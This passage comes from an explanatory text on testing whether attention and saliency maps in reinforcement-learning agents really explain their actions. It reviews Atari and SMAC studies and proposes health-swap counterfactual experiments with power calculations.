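Instead of overriding the attention weights, a researcher can leave the network unchanged and alter the battle. This helps with a problem that affects every attention map from ordinary play, which is that the same event can raise both an agent's attention to an enemy and its attacks on that enemy.

### When attention and attack share a cause

An enemy that comes into view gains a token with real features. A few steps later the agent can attack it and earn reward for the damage. Attention and attacks would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The first battle that Jeon and colleagues describe fits this pattern. Attention shifted to enemy tokens at first contact, as we would expect from almost any attention layer that uses enemy features.

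Distance and low health can have the same effect during a fight, since an agent may both attend to and shoot the nearest or weakest enemy. Teammates also influence both attention and target choice, because their shots lower an enemy's health and their last actions appear in the agent's observation.

### What to compare a match rate with

Suppose two agents each attack 100 times with three enemies in range, and each targets the enemy with the largest attention weight in 60 of those attacks. The table uses invented numbers to break the attacks down by distance.

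| What happened | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the nearest enemy, which had the largest weight | 57 | 35 |
| Attacked the nearest enemy, but another had the largest weight | 13 | 35 |
| Attacked a more distant enemy, which had the largest weight | 3 | 25 |
| Attacked a more distant enemy, but the nearest had the largest weight | 25 | 3 |
| Attacked one distant enemy, but the other had the largest weight | 2 | 2 |

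Both agents attacked the nearest enemy in 70 of the 100 steps, so always naming the nearest enemy would predict the target better than reading the attention map, which was right 60 times. The map still did much better than random guessing, which would be right about 33 times and, if the steps were independent, would reach 60 less than once in a million tries.

How much the map adds to a prediction based on distance varies by agent. For agent A, it adds almost nothing, since the target is the nearest enemy in 70 per cent of the steps where the map favours that enemy and in 72 per cent of the others. For agent B, the figures are 92 and 56 per cent, so the map does improve the prediction. Researchers should therefore compare predictions from distance alone with predictions from distance and attention together, on battles not used to fit either.

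The same comparison should include health, unit type and teammates' last actions. Even then, attention might predict the target only because both depend on something the researcher left out, such as information in the history token. If the researcher instead changes one feature and holds the others fixed, they don't have to list every possible cause.

### Agents that followed the wrong paddle

In some games, ordinary play rarely shows which of two objects an agent is acting on. In the Atari game Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from either object. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that scored well and had sensible-looking importance maps. When they hid the opponent's paddle, the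 agents failed even to catch the ball.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, which the maps don't show. The maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent is following everything relevant. A combat agent could take a similar shortcut. If its teammates usually shoot the weakest enemy, it could pick the same target by copying their last actions, without using any enemy's health.

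A score can also fall after such a change for other reasons, such as the game becoming harder. To test whether added difficulty was the cause, Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 Atari games and an altered version of each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. The agents did much worse. Even those trained with IMPALA, which lost less than the other standard methods, had their scores fall by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Added difficulty therefore can't explain most of the agents' losses, but the altered screens may still have been unlike anything in their training. A staged battle is easier to interpret if it uses positions and health values that occur in normal play.

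### Turning claims about maps into experiments

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reports an early set of such tests on saliency maps. A saliency map colours each part of an image by how strongly it affects a network's output, and the network doesn't need an attention layer. In a survey of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency or attention maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with an experiment to test it. None of the 9 claims based on attention maps came with such an experiment.

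Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing game states in copies of Atari games that let them set the position of every object. One hypothesis concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. When the agent had cleared a tunnel through the wall, the saliency map highlighted it, which seemed to support a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The tunnel's saliency fell when they moved it left and rose when they moved it right, so the original saliency had depended partly on the tunnel's position.

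The other two experiments used Amidar, in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered that display in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The alterations reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score over time stayed much the same, so a map can evidently look the same despite a large change in behaviour. Across three kinds of saliency map, changes in saliency accounted for at most about 8 per cent of the variation in how much the reward changed.

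The last experiment is the closest to combat. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, so Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames and then moved enemies nearer or farther away. The table gives the results for saliency maps made by blurring small parts of the image. A negative slope means that enemies are more salient when they are nearer.

| Enemy | Slope in ordinary play | Slope when researchers moved the enemy |
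|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.052 | −0.374 |
| 2 | −0.043 | 0.536 |
| 3 | −0.065 | −0.039 |
| 4 | −0.103 | −0.005 |
| 5 | −0.062 | −0.083 |

In ordinary play, all five enemies were slightly more salient at close range. When the researchers moved the enemies, some slopes were positive and others negative, and only enemy 1's differed clearly from zero. Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency. But their p-values imply standard errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.4 for the slopes in the right-hand column, which is larger than any slope in ordinary play. The experiment was therefore too imprecise to distinguish no effect from an effect of the size seen in ordinary play. The researchers also measured only the saliency map in this experiment, and didn't report whether the agent moved away from the enemies they had placed nearby.

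### Choosing between two balls

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured both the map and the behaviour. Most of their agents are convolutional networks with no attention weights, and "attention" in the title means input attribution. The method divides credit for the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The researchers add up the shares within each object and average the totals over 50 fixed inputs.

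Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained 50 agents on each. The baseline has one ball. The distractor version adds a second ball that earns nothing, and in the dual version the agent gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. The agents' attribution was higher for the original ball in the distractor version and for the second ball in the dual version.

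The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents interacted most with the ball that had the most attribution. Attribution followed the same pattern in further agents trained with the balls' colours swapped, so it did not depend on colour. Someone who knew only the reward rules might not have predicted that agents from the distractor version would still go for the worthless ball in some trials, but this matched the smaller share of attribution it received.

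The result shows that attribution can indicate what an agent will pursue, but not that one causes the other, because the reward differed between the versions and could have shaped both. The second ball also moved differently in the dual version, passing straight through the opponent's paddle. The attribution is an average over 50 inputs, so it describes an agent's general preference, while a combat map is supposed to identify a target at a particular step.

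Another of their experiments changed objects directly in the game Breakout. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN gave about 60 per cent of their attribution to the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour eliminated nearly all of the DQN and QR-DQN agents' reward at some points in training but hardly affected the A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall had little effect on any of the agents.

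These methods differ in many ways, but Beylier and colleagues also varied one setting within DQN, the number of past steps it stores for training. Storing more steps raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 per cent and made the agents more sensitive to the colour change, although each setting had only three agents.

This is good evidence for attribution, but not for attention weights. Attribution accounts for every path through the network, including the residual connections that an attention map leaves out.

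### Attention as a bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind made a stronger claim for attention weights themselves in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). They write that building attention into an agent "gives more assurance that attended regions are indeed the cause" of its actions than other saliency methods do.

Their design gives this claim some support. A vision network turns each Atari frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. Four attention heads each take a weighted average over the grid, and the part of the network that chooses actions receives the image only through these averages. Unlike UPDeT and ATM, this agent has no separate enemy tokens, so a position with almost no weight in any head contributes almost nothing at that step.

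In one of three tests of the maps, Mott and colleagues inserted a picture of a fish into the submarine game Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish was not part of the game and could not die, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent wasn't just repeating a memorized sequence. But the fish's arrival could have changed the attention and the action together, as an enemy's arrival can in SMAC.

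They also zeroed every weight smaller than a tenth of the head's largest and rescaled the rest. Over 15 runs per game, the agents scored 88 to 116 per cent of their original scores in four games, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 points. The agents could therefore manage without most of the small weights, although the data are also compatible with a loss of a fifth in Breakout. The test doesn't show which of the large weights affected an action.

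Finally, they blurred one small area of the image at a time and measured how the agent's output changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the sensitive areas matched the attention maps well, but one head's region mainly affected the choice of action, while another's mainly affected the estimate of future reward. So even in this network, a bright area on an attention map may have little to do with the action.

The attention maps are also limited because the vision network mixes information from neighbouring positions and earlier frames before attention is applied. A weight on one position can therefore bring in information about an object somewhere else. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps don't necessarily explain a decision fully.

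The later experiments by Atrey and colleagues and by Delfosse and colleagues used other kinds of networks, so they don't refute the claim, but they show that a sensible map and a successful agent are not enough to establish a cause. The bottleneck justifies more confidence that the agent gathered information from a bright region, but we still need a test to tell whether that information changed its action. That confidence is less justified for combat networks with action binding, because they may lack such a bottleneck.

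### Swapping the health of two enemies

None of the SMAC papers described so far changes one enemy's state and compares the effect on the attention weights with the effect on the agent's choice of target. Such experiments are uncommon in the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that few methods explain an action by finding a change to the input that would lead to a different action.

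A simple version for 3m would start from a step where two enemies are within range and about equally far away, since a much nearer enemy might be the better target whatever its health. One has all 45 of its hit points, the other has 9, and the agent attacks one of them. The researcher copies the agent's observation, swaps the two health values and runs the policy again, keeping everything else the same, including the history token and the mask of legal actions.

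For each run, the researcher records the attack scores, the chosen action and the attention weights on both enemies. They need to decide in advance which row of attention weights to read, because the agent's own rows and the attack rows can favour different units, as they often did in the published ATM battle.

The swapped values are ordinary ones, so the observation should be closer to the network's training data than one with a blanked enemy. It may still conflict with the agent's memory. The history token may record enemy 2 losing health, and teammates' last actions may show them shooting at it. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes of this kind would not work well for agents with memory.

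The researcher can make the swap in the game before the agents can see either enemy, then play both versions of the battle from the start. The agents' memories will then match what they see, but the two battles may develop differently after contact, so the researcher should compare the first attacks. Alternatively, the researcher can use the edited observations but choose steps where no teammate has recently fired at either enemy. If both approaches give similar results, a conflict between the agents' memories and their observations is unlikely to explain them.

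The design of the tokens can also make the result misleading. Suppose the two enemies are identical except for their health, and their tokens contain no numbers identifying them. Swapping their health then turns each token into the other, so the attention weights and attack scores also swap. A policy that always attended to the healthy enemy and attacked the weak one would therefore shift both its attention and its target after every swap, even though it never attacked the enemy it attended to most.

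Enemies at equal distance stand in different directions, so the symmetry isn't exact, but it may be close if direction has little effect on the policy. A researcher should therefore check that attention moves to the new target, not just that it moves. They should also try raising the weak enemy to full health while leaving the other alone, and placing the weak enemy farther away than the healthy one. The second variation shows what happens when distance and health favour different enemies.

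### Four possible outcomes

The results are easiest to interpret in states where the map initially seems right: the weak enemy has the larger weight and the agent attacks it. The researcher should also report how many states this leaves out, because a map that rarely fits the target to begin with has already failed. After the swap, there are four main outcomes:

| Larger attention weight | Target | Interpretation |
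|---|---|---|
| Moves to the newly weak enemy | Moves to the newly weak enemy | Attention and target both respond to health |
| Moves | Stays | Attention responds to health, but this does not change the target |
| Stays | Moves | Health changes the target without changing which enemy is brighter |
| Stays | Stays | Health does not decide either one in this state |

The agent might also retreat or attack a third enemy, and the researcher should count those cases separately.

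If attention and target change together, the attention map has correctly tracked the change of target. But health may still be a shared cause that affects the attention weights and, separately, affects the attack score through the direct route. To test this, the researcher can swap the health values but impose the attention weights from before the swap. If the agent still changes its target, the change in attention was not necessary. The researcher can also keep the original health values and impose the weights from after the swap. If this alone changes the target, the new weights were enough to cause the change. Both sets of weights come from the policy's own calculations on realistic inputs, so they are less artificial than shuffled or uniform weights.

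If changing an enemy's health shifts the network's attention but not its choice of target, the network may be using that health to estimate future reward. The attention head that located the hidden base in Generals.io may be a similar case. Straka and colleagues examined attention from the value token, which their network uses to estimate the likely result of the game. The network scores its moves from other tokens, so this attention could affect a move only if those tokens took in information from the value token in a later layer.

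If the swap changes the target but not the order of the attention weights, someone reading the attention map would name the wrong enemy. The enemy's health has probably either reached the attack score through a residual connection or changed the value vectors without reordering the weights. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their robot policy, although they changed its internal vectors rather than the scene.

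If a change in health moves neither the target nor the attention map, the agent may be choosing by direction, by its teammates' targets or by habit. Such a state provides little evidence about the map, because there is no new target for the map to follow. If many states gave this result, the researcher would need to change something other than health.

### How many states and training runs

Suppose the target changes in 60 per cent of the states where attention shifts and in 50 per cent of those where it doesn't. A researcher would need about 390 states in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Each state should come from a separate battle.

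The number of training runs matters too, as the reversal in Hong's results showed. The next table shows the 95 per cent margin of error for the share of states in which attention and target move together, assuming that the true share is around 50 per cent and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Training runs | States per run | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
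| 5 | 100 | ±13.9 |
| 10 | 100 | ±8.0 |
| 10 | 400 | ±7.4 |
| 20 | 100 | ±5.2 |

With ten runs, testing four times as many states barely narrows the margin of error, while doubling the number of runs narrows it by about a third. Ten runs with 100 states each would be a reasonable minimum. If the runs in a pilot study differ more than expected, the researcher should train more policies before collecting more states.
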